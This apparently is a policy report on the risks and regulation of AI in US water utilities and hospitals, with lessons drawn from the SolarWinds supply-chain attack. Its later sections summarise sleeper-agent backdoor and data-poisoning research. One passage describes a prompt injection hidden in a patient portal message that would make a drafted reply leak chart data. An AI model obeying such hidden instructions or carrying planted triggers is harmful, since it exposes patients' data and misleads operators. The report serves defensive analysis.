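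Micro-Comm, a small Kansas company that makes controllers for wastewater plants, found on 31 July that hackers had got into its systems in a separate attack. A ransomware group then posted what it said were nearly 850,000 company files, according to a Reuters story in The Algemeiner, *Hack of Water Sector Supplier Draws FBI Scrutiny* (2026). The company said the breach was unrelated to the attacks on water systems and that the files held no customer passwords, though they reportedly included customer names and product diagrams. In SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, Kevin Surace, who runs a security company, argued that protecting the utility "is only half the problem" when one supplier supports hundreds of utilities.

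The federal response began with alerts and technical help. WaterISAC, which shares security information across the water sector, held a call for its roughly 400 members (OPB, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The country has about 50,000 community water systems, so most had to get the news another way. On 31 August the White House started Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas in which technology companies give poorer water systems free cybersecurity and AI tools (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*).

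DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, and the National Rural Water Association opened the Water Watch Center in August. It serves utilities with fewer than 10,000 customers, which make up 91% of community systems, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center Launches to Defend Rural Utilities from Cyberattacks* (2026). Five security firms monitor the utilities' networks. When a firm finds a problem, it tells the utility, which can fix it or ask for a volunteer expert, according to Channel Dive. By November the center was giving free help to utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*).

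### Bills in Congress

Two approaches to mandatory standards are before Congress. One, the Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act, introduced in the House in April 2025, would have a new body outside the federal government lead the writing of cybersecurity requirements under EPA oversight, according to AWWA (2025). The AWWA, which had fought the EPA's memorandum, supports this bill, and so do the private water companies. Their association, NAWC (2026), said after the attacks that the lack of uniform standards leaves too many systems vulnerable. The industry seems to object more to who writes the rules than to having them.

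The other approach is to give the power directly to the EPA. Senators Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) in August. It would let the EPA make utilities fix weaknesses it finds and require cybersecurity evaluations at large utilities. Willson calls the bill effectively a second attempt at the 2023 approach and reports that Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate committee that now has it, prefers more resources for utilities. That committee unanimously approved a broader water bill with cybersecurity money in July, but the full Senate had not passed it, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026).

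None of these measures appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that do not pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse. Water utilities therefore still have no federal minimum standard for cybersecurity. New York's order that utilities list their AI covers water utilities in that state.

All the federal bills concern attacks. A standards body could write rules on remote connections that would cover a carelessly installed MCP server. Its work would probably not cover an assistant's wrong answer about a pump or an unannounced change of model, because neither involves an intruder.

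### What a small utility stands to gain

A small utility may still gain more from an AI assistant than it risks. Rural systems run old equipment on little money and usually have no security expert on staff. If a controller fails at two in the morning, an assistant that can answer questions from the manual may be the only help available. Emerson sells its advisor partly as a way to keep what experienced staff know after they leave.

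The intrusions partly support the argument. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the attackers used weaknesses that basic, long-known controls would have fixed. An assistant that helped a town find its exposed controllers and set better passwords could have prevented some of the trouble without access to the plant's controls. Washington has taken up the idea too. Besides the Texas pilot, a House bill from September 2026 would spend $100 million to give infrastructure operators free access to leading AI models, according to Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.

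Small utilities have the most to gain from AI assistants but are the least able to check the answers. Capito said of them that "they don't know what to ask for", and that applies to dealing with AI vendors as much as with security firms. Fading manual skills add to the risk, because the FBI found that the harm in the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation.

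An assistant is easiest to justify when it answers from manuals or reviews security settings and has no connection to the control network. A mistake there wastes time, and a person can check most answers against the manual. Connecting an assistant to live data may be worthwhile at a plant that has someone to review its answers. Letting it send commands is hard to justify at small utilities for now, because neither Emerson nor the connector vendors have published error rates from working plants.

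The free Texas pilot runs for six months, after which a town that has come to rely on the tool will have to pay for it or go back to its old way of working.

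## Language models in hospital record software

Hospitals in the United States buy software under more federal rules than water utilities do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software before sale, and a separate federal office certifies record systems. Language models entered hospitals mainly through tools that draft physicians' replies to patients, summarise charts and turn recorded conversations into visit notes. Neither scheme fits these tools well.

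### Drafts from the record vendor

A hospital keeps its charts, prescriptions, test results and messages in an electronic health record. Epic, a Wisconsin company, supplies that software to roughly 40% of US acute care hospitals. In April 2023 Epic and Microsoft announced that Epic's software would use OpenAI's models, which Microsoft hosts on its cloud. One of the first uses was answering patients' messages:

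1. A patient writes to the clinic through its website or app.
2. Epic's software sends the message to the model, along with parts of the patient's chart and standing instructions that the hospital can adjust.
3. A draft reply appears in the physician's inbox.
4. The physician edits the draft, or ignores it and writes a new reply, and sends the message under their own name.

In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records*, a 2024 study of this feature, a patient wrote that their knee no longer hurt but their elbow now did. The model drafted a 103-word reply, and the physician sent one of 59 words. The draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy and explained where test results would appear.

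AI-drafted replies to patient messages have had a modest effect so far. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. The live trials mainly ran in Epic's record software, often with OpenAI's GPT-4. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

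OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4, so those trials do not describe the drafts physicians see in their inboxes today. In August 2025 Epic also announced its own note-drafting tool, which uses Microsoft's speech technology, and models trained on its customers' pooled patient records. These models predict medical events instead of writing prose.

### Notes from recorded speech

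Physicians call the note-drafting tools ambient scribes. A phone or computer records the visit, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model arranges the transcript into a note. The physician then corrects and signs the note. Some hospitals buy a scribe from a specialist company that connects it to the record, and others switch on the record vendor's own. If a specialist company licenses its language model from another company, the hospital has one more supplier to ask about changes.

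*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an October 2026 article by clinicians who used Epic's scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, reports about 30% less documentation time per outpatient visit in a first evaluation. Physicians also looked at their patients more. But the scribe wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (Dutch for "plant care") and recorded the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

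The clinicians also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about their cancer history. That mistake is more dangerous than a prescription for plant care because it reads like something a doctor would write, so someone is more likely to act on it.

### How many hospitals use generative AI

In 2024, the most recent year with national survey figures, 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI inside their health record software and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The survey covered 2,174 non-federal acute care hospitals. If those hospitals kept to their plans, the share passed 56% by the end of 2025. Laurent's September 2026 compilation, *AI Adoption US Hospitals Survey Data*, still used the 2024 figure.

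The survey counted only generative AI built into the record software, and TechTarget's *Survey* reports that adoption varied by record vendor. Neither article gives the share of hospitals that got the model from their record vendor. The closest figure is for predictive AI, the older kind that estimates risks such as a patient's return to hospital within a month. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had some from their record vendor.

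Nong and colleagues also found that 61% of these hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias on that data. By 2024, 82% were evaluating accuracy by some method and 79% were monitoring the tools after launch, Healthcare Dive reports. Those percentages somewhat overstate how thoroughly hospitals check their tools, because a hospital counts even if it evaluated only one. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), the federal brief behind the 2024 figures, reports that fewer hospitals checked all or most of their models.

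Hospitals probably test generative AI locally less often than they test models that predict risk. They can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but someone has to read an AI-drafted note to find out whether it is right.

### Whether physicians catch a bad draft

Hospitals rely on physicians to catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians to answer patient messages in a simulated inbox that supplied drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one physician addressed all four errors, and physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

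The experiment is small, and its physicians had never met the patients. A doctor who has treated someone for years would notice some mistakes that a stranger would miss. Still, the result does not depend on which model is in use, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and measured how well the physicians caught them.

Clinicians in the live trials edited nearly every draft they used. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true. Physicians in a live clinic can discard a poor draft, and they can shorten a message or warm its tone without correcting a wrong dose. A hospital that tracks how often physicians edit drafts is therefore not measuring how often they catch errors.

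Fluent writing makes a model's drafts harder to check. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged 10 replies to patients from GPT-3.5 and 10 from doctors. The professionals found no significant difference in accuracy and rated the model's replies higher for empathy. They recognised the model's replies 73% of the time but the doctors' replies only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

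The same review covers a test by Tse and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from the people who manage their accounts, usually parents. When a parent or other account manager had written the message, the model recognised this 76% of the time. In fewer than 1% of cases it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. A busy physician could easily overlook either mistake, because every sentence in the reply may be medically correct.

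Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a physician who has read 500 good drafts in a row may stop looking for mistakes.

### Errors in drafted notes

Asgari and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of a GPT-4 system that drafts clinical notes, varying its instructions and steps. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in what the researchers describe as the largest manual evaluation of its kind. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of these sentences were hallucinated and that the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

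Even a low error rate per sentence can affect many notes. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and 44% of hallucinations are serious, about 0.65% of sentences contain a serious one. About 18% of 30-sentence notes would then contain at least one if errors fell independently. A physician with 20 patients a day would sign three or four such notes unless they caught the errors. The true share of notes is probably lower because errors cluster. The 1.47% average also includes versions of the system that the researchers later improved. They reported that better instructions and workflow brought major errors below the published rates for notes written by people.

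Commercial products show the same kinds of error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care in 2025, and all six left something out at least once.

Omissions are the harder problem for a reviewer, as they are for the staff who read Genie's reports in California. Unlike those staff, a physician who checks a visit note was in the room an hour earlier and may notice what is missing. That advantage disappears when the tool summarises an existing chart. Staff read a summary of a long hospital stay to avoid reading the chart, and if the summary leaves out an allergy, nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

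Hospitals can measure these errors without a research budget. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They rated 356 of the notes, about a dozen per physician, for hallucinations, bias, and information wrongly left out or added, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

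A sample of 356 notes is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if none of the notes had contained a serious mistake, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.8%. The sample would be enough to show that a scribe did much worse in one specialty or, if the hospital repeated the test, that its notes got worse after an update.

Outside researchers have less information. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a June 2026 study at one medical group, relied on physicians to audit their own notes. It explains that independent checks are difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products.

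### When decision software escapes FDA review

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be one if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
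3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In 2022 the FDA read the third condition narrowly, so software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Under its January 2026 guidance, the agency intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce the device rules, when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software might read that a patient is allergic to the usual antibiotics and recommend the only remaining option. That software was a device under the 2022 reading, but its vendor may now be able to sell it without review.

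Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law. The agency could therefore withdraw the concession without new legislation. It also does not define "clinically appropriate", so the vendor makes the first judgment about whether its product qualifies. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change a bit confusing, because the guidance still treats a specific diagnostic or treatment output as failing the third condition.

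The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model that answers clinical questions to meet. The model can cite a guideline and the lab result it used, and a physician can look both up. But the model also generates the explanation that connects them, and that explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The condition also assumes that professionals will check. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were able to, and most of them still let errors through.

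Note drafting usually stays outside FDA review because a scribe that writes down what the physician and patient said is not diagnosing anyone. The 2016 law also excludes administrative software and many functions of record systems, as long as they do not interpret the data. A scribe is more likely to need FDA review if it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned during the visit. Even then, according to Covington, the January guidance gives vendors some leeway, because it covers software that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a report summary with a specific diagnostic suggestion.

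The exemption for decision software applies only when the user is a health professional. A tool that sent medical advice straight to patients could count as a medical device, so whether a physician sends each reply affects a reply tool's legal status as well as its safety.

### The disclosure duty on record vendors

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing records, so the large vendors seek certification. A condition of certification can therefore bind the vendor in the middle of the supply chain, which few other US rules do.

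ONC used that power for AI. Since January 2025, certified software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list, which includes who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer maintains it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information current. People in the industry call this set of facts a model card and compare it to a nutrition label.

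The duty applied to tools supplied by the record vendor, and it covered software that learns from data to predict, classify or recommend. A sepsis alert clearly qualified. A language model that suggested a treatment could also qualify, but one that only wrote up a conversation was hard to fit under that definition.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card as part of a wider deregulation known as HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 intact (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). It still removed the model card and the risk-management duty, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority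 of commenters opposed removing the model card.

The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Until then, vendors must still give customers the 31 facts, so a hospital can ask for them now and keep a copy.

ONC also wants outside AI systems to reach records more easily. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the agency looks forward to combining the standard interfaces for health records with the Model Context Protocol. It wants future interfaces to allow more than read-only access, which would mean an assistant's mistake could change a patient's record.

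### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises patients' charts and drafts notes for hospital staff. At least four Texas hospitals used it and sent patient data to the company in real time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 (also 0.001%).

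By the statistical rule that gave the 0.8% above, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error to support such a claim. Reading them at two minutes each would take reviewers 10,000 hours.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and concluded that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. He relied on the state's consumer protection statute, which bans misleading claims in trade and was not written for AI. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying anything. It denied breaking the law or misstating its hallucination rate, and publicly objected to how Paxton's office described the agreement.

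Pieces agreed to disclose the accuracy of its products truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them, according to the Texas Attorney General. If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes from the settlement that states do not need new legislation to regulate AI.

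Consumer protection law concerns what a seller tells its customers, so Paxton could act because Pieces had published a number. He would have had a much weaker case against a vendor with a worse product and vaguer advertising. Enforcement also depends on an attorney general taking an interest, and it comes after hospitals have bought the software. Still, Paxton's action reached a vendor whose product had no FDA review, and it imposed duties similar to the model card requirement that ONC is now removing.

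### Which rules reach a note-drafting tool

One federal rule on clinical algorithms will still apply broadly after 28 December 2026. It bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and it requires hospitals, as the operators of tools that support care decisions, to look for bias in those tools.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a tool that only drafts notes? |
|---|---|---|
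| FDA device review | The product's maker | Usually not |
| Model card (ends 28 December 2026) | Certified record vendors | Probably not, unless the tool also predicts or recommends |
| Federal nondiscrimination rule | The hospital | Only where the tool affects care decisions |
| Texas consumer protection law | Any vendor selling in Texas | Yes, but only for misleading claims about it |

All four rules deal mainly with wrong or biased output. They do less to address other risks, such as a vendor replacing the model behind a scribe over a weekend. The risk-management duty on certified vendors came closest to covering such a change, because it required them to keep monitoring their predictive tools.

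Tampering is easier in a hospital than in a control room, because any patient can send text to the model. Someone could hide an instruction in a portal message to try to make the model's draft reply reveal part of the chart. In most cases the reply would go only to that patient, but it could also reach a parent or former spouse who manages the account. Medical devices that connect to the internet must come with a component list, while ordinary record software does not have to.

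Because so many hospitals use Epic, hundreds of them could receive the same faulty drafting feature in one update, much as a faulty CrowdStrike security update disabled computers at many hospitals in July 2024. If the model stopped working altogether, the outage would at first slow physicians down more than it would endanger patients, since physicians can still type. Hospitals already rehearse working on paper when the record system fails, but a clinic that has booked shorter visits because of its AI scribe would fall behind within a day.

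### Lighter rules or more testing

ONC said it was dropping the model card because clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients and because compliance discouraged investment. The agency also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The department expects all of HTI-5's changes, not just the AI provisions, to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the rule.

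Delaying these tools also has drawbacks. Physicians spend hours on paperwork, and *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a US evaluation in which self-reported burnout fell significantly within 30 days of adopting an AI scribe. Tired people also make errors in their notes. A rule that kept a good scribe out of a clinic for a year could do more harm than the scribe's mistakes, and a label would not have prevented the line about chemotherapy.

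Against this, some commenters told ONC that the label's real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. These staff could use it before a purchase and then compare the vendor's promises with the results. ONC is probably right about use at the bedside, but that does not answer the commenters' point. ONC's reliance on the FDA is even weaker, because many of the tools inside a record system fall outside FDA review, and the January guidance increased their number.

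Nonalgorithmic describes what checking found in a six-state Medicare pilot where AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the approval rate to 84%, approving more than half of the requests the software had not approved. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, an incentive that scribe companies lack. The public knows the reversal rate only because someone kept the records and a lawsuit forced their release.

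The dispute over the label matters less for note drafting because the label barely covered these tools. Someone has to read a sample of notes, and the 2024 pilot shows that a medical group can read about a dozen per physician. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and asking for them again with every model update. The hospital would then also know when to repeat its test.

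Small hospitals will have as much trouble as small waterworks getting such terms. After 28 December, they can no longer count on a certified vendor to show them those facts without such terms.

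## SolarWinds: a tampered update from a trusted vendor

A hospital that asks its record vendor what is inside a product relies on the vendor to know. For months in 2020, SolarWinds, a Texas software company, unknowingly shipped malicious code to thousands of customers in official updates to Orion, its network-monitoring program. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The attack did not involve AI, but it led the government to set security terms for software suppliers, and some of those terms would also help against a tampered model.

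### How the code got into the update

Administrators often give Orion wide access to their systems so that it can watch everything, which makes it valuable to an intruder, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. That alert and the company's own account, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, give the main steps:

1. The attackers got hold of login credentials and spent at least nine months inside SolarWinds' systems.
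2. In October 2019 they rehearsed by inserting code into a build of Orion. A build is the automated step that turns programmers' source code into the program customers install.
3. They then put a backdoor, or hidden entrance, into the builds that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. They left the source code alone, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing.
4. SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its genuine certificate and offered them for download.
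5. On a customer's server, the code contacted the attackers in messages that looked like normal Orion traffic. The attackers then chose which customers to pursue.

The attack came to light in December 2020, and on 13 December CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected devices. It could only advise utilities, hospitals and other customers. Agencies that complied lost their network monitor at once, so the tampering also led to loss of access.

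### Why the signature did not help

To sign an update, a vendor computes a hash of the finished file and encrypts it with a secret key. The customer's computer checks this signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Both were true of the Orion updates because the attackers had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it.

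A software bill of materials would not have revealed the tampering either. SolarWinds would have computed the hash from the tampered file, so every customer's copy would have matched it.

Customers who tried the update on a test machine first were unlikely to notice anything. The security company FireEye found that the malicious code checked for signs of a researcher's test environment and stopped running if it found any. The code also waited for unpredictable periods between attempts to contact the attackers.

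The backdoor reached customers who updated promptly that spring but not those who stayed on an older version. Customers who ran Orion on a server without internet access were also safe, because the code could not reach the attackers. Isolation would protect a plant less well against a tampered model, which can give an operator bad advice without an internet connection.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different login credentials and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. The comparison can catch tampering that happens before the software is signed, which a signature cannot reveal.

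### How many customers it reached

CISA (2021) and its partner agencies put the number of affected customers at about 18,000. They said the attackers had gone further into the systems of a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies. SolarWinds says the 18,000 figure counts downloads and includes customers who never installed the update. It estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update.

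The government later identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers had targeted, according to SecurityWeek. The two counts may differ because CISA found that the attackers had entered some organizations without using Orion, for example by guessing passwords. By either count, they exploited fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the code.

That December, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the bulk power grid, asked its members how exposed they were, CyberScoop reported. The compromise affected 25% of electric utilities, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024). Utility Dive reported that a much smaller number found the software in their operational technology, and that NERC detected no further activity by the attackers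 at utilities. David Doggett, a strategist at a security company, warned at the time that the attackers might have left something in equipment for later use.

NERC could ask that question because CISA had listed the five affected Orion versions, and a utility could check its own version against the list. If a serious flaw were found in a general-purpose model, many utilities would first have to ask their vendors which version their products used. A vendor might not have recorded which version was in use on a given day.

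### What Washington asked of software suppliers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), on 12 May 2021. The order works largely through government contracts. It called for terms that would require companies running computer services for federal agencies to keep security records and report incidents promptly, within three days of detection for the most severe. The order covers only the federal government's own systems, including operational technology as well as office computers.

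The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to produce guidelines for judging software and the companies that make it. NIST's main document on the subject is the Secure Software Development Framework, a voluntary set of practices in four groups: preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, writing software with few weaknesses, and responding to weaknesses found later. They include separating and securing the environments where a company builds its software, which is where the attackers got into Orion.

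In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned the guidance into a condition of sale. Agencies had to obtain a signed statement, called an attestation, before they used certain outside software. On a form written by CISA, the producer declared that it:

- built the software in a secure environment;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy;
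- kept records of where its components came from;
- used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities.

The process ran across the government from 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). Its weakness was that producers vouched for themselves, so a company in SolarWinds' position could have signed in good faith while attackers were inside its build system.

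Biden's Executive Order 14144 of 16 January 2025 was meant to fix this. According to National Law Review, contractors would have sent their attestations to CISA, which would have set up a program to audit and verify them. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) acknowledges that critical infrastructure relies on software providers too. The order also called for the government to publish the results, so a town waterworks could have looked up a vendor that sold to federal agencies.

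President Trump removed those provisions on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), but the order continued work on the framework. It gave NIST until 1 December 2025 to publish a preliminary update and told it to finish the update within 120 days of publishing it. The order also told the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to handle weaknesses in AI software through their existing processes for software vulnerabilities. That instruction covers the agencies' own work and puts no duty on vendors.

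On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the attestation requirement. In a memo to agencies, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) criticized the old policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real security investment, and for neglecting insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, but each now decides what proof to ask of a supplier. They may keep using the attestation form and require a software bill of materials in their contracts.

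The January OMB memo still endorses the resources created under the policy it ends, according to SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts*. The 2021 order remains in effect. Trump's June 2025 order did not rescind it, as LexBlog notes, and the January memo withdraws only two OMB memoranda.

### The case against the company

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. The suit concerned the company's statements about its security practices and its disclosures after the breach (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025). On 2 July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle (McGuireWoods, *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO*, 2025).

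Instead, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice on 20 November 2025, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says only that the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

Even if the suit had succeeded, it would have done little for a utility because, like the Texas attorney general's action against Pieces Technologies, it concerned only what a company had said about its product. The United States has no general security standard that ordinary commercial software must meet before sale.

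### The incident-reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) puts its duties on operators. President Biden signed it on 15 March 2022, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Congress acted partly because SolarWinds and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, had shown how little the government learned from voluntary reports. Covered organizations will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

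None of this binds anyone until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed a version in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and held town halls on the rule in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) read the town halls as a sign that the final rule was taking shape. The next target was September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

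CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule was still pending on 10 November, and for now CISA can demand reports only from federal civilian agencies. A water utility that finds hackers in its control system can therefore still choose whether to tell CISA, more than four years after the law passed.

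The final text was not public when it went to review, so its scope is uncertain. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists who must report among the open issues. The 2024 proposal covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people, as well as companies that make or integrate operational technology, so it would have applied to some vendors directly. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope.

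The law would cover some failures of an AI product better than others. On 9 November CISA released a new form for voluntary reports, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. Neither wrong dosing advice from an assistant nor a vendor's overnight replacement of a model fits these categories. Deliberate tampering with a model probably would. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the operator has reason to believe something happened, and a utility whose assistant runs in the cloud may not have one until its vendor tells it about the problem.

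### The same safeguards on a product with a model inside

Suppose a vendor sells waterworks an assistant that answers questions about pumps. The vendor starts with a general-purpose model that anyone can download and trains it further on pump manuals. It could install the result on a server at each plant or host it in the cloud.

| Safeguard | Model installed at the plant | Model hosted in the cloud |
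|---|---|---|
| Signature on an update | Shows that the model file came from the vendor | The operator receives no file to check |
| Comparison of separate builds | Works for the surrounding program, but not for the training | The same, and only the companies running the service can do it |
| Limits on access | Reduce the damage a tampered model can do | The same, though plant data still leaves the site |
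| Notice of an incident | Has to come from the vendor | May have to pass from developer to host to vendor to operator |
| Scan of the source code | Does not show how the model will answer | The same, and the operator has no copy to scan |

Of the defenses against a tampered update, access control applies best to AI models, because it works even if nobody notices the tampering. Orion was a good target because customers had given it access to so much of their networks. An assistant that can read six tank levels and send no commands is far less useful to an attacker, whichever model it uses.

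Some build security measures also work for AI models. The vendor can record the hash of the model it downloaded, restrict who may alter the file, and check before each delivery that it is shipping the version it tested. But SolarWinds' method of comparing three builds does not work for training. A vendor can arrange for the same source code to produce matching programs, but two training runs usually produce models with different weights even when nobody has interfered. Repeating the training of a large model would also be expensive.

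Scanning the source code helps least with a language model. SolarWinds uses such scans because people and software tools can read the instructions in ordinary code. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably predict its answers by reading them. A scan can find ordinary malicious code packed into a model file, which ASD's ACSC and its partners warned about, but it cannot rule out behaviour that someone planted through the training data.

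Researchers have planted such habits in models on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues (2025), in a study with the UK AI Security Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Subtly bad advice might be harder to plant than gibberish, though people would also be less likely to notice it.

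If someone tampers with a model before a vendor downloads it, the vendor can inherit such a trigger without anyone breaking into its systems. The vendor's signature on the product would still be genuine, as SolarWinds' was. Testing the model with ordinary pump questions would probably miss the trigger.

NIST extended its framework to cover generative AI in July 2024. The extension adds tasks such as checking training data for signs of tampering before use and protecting model weights from theft or alteration. NIST wrote it for model developers, companies that build products on their models, and buyers, so a waterworks could take questions from it for a purchase contract. But the extension is voluntary and doesn't cover how a system is operated after delivery, which is when a plant would notice an unannounced change.

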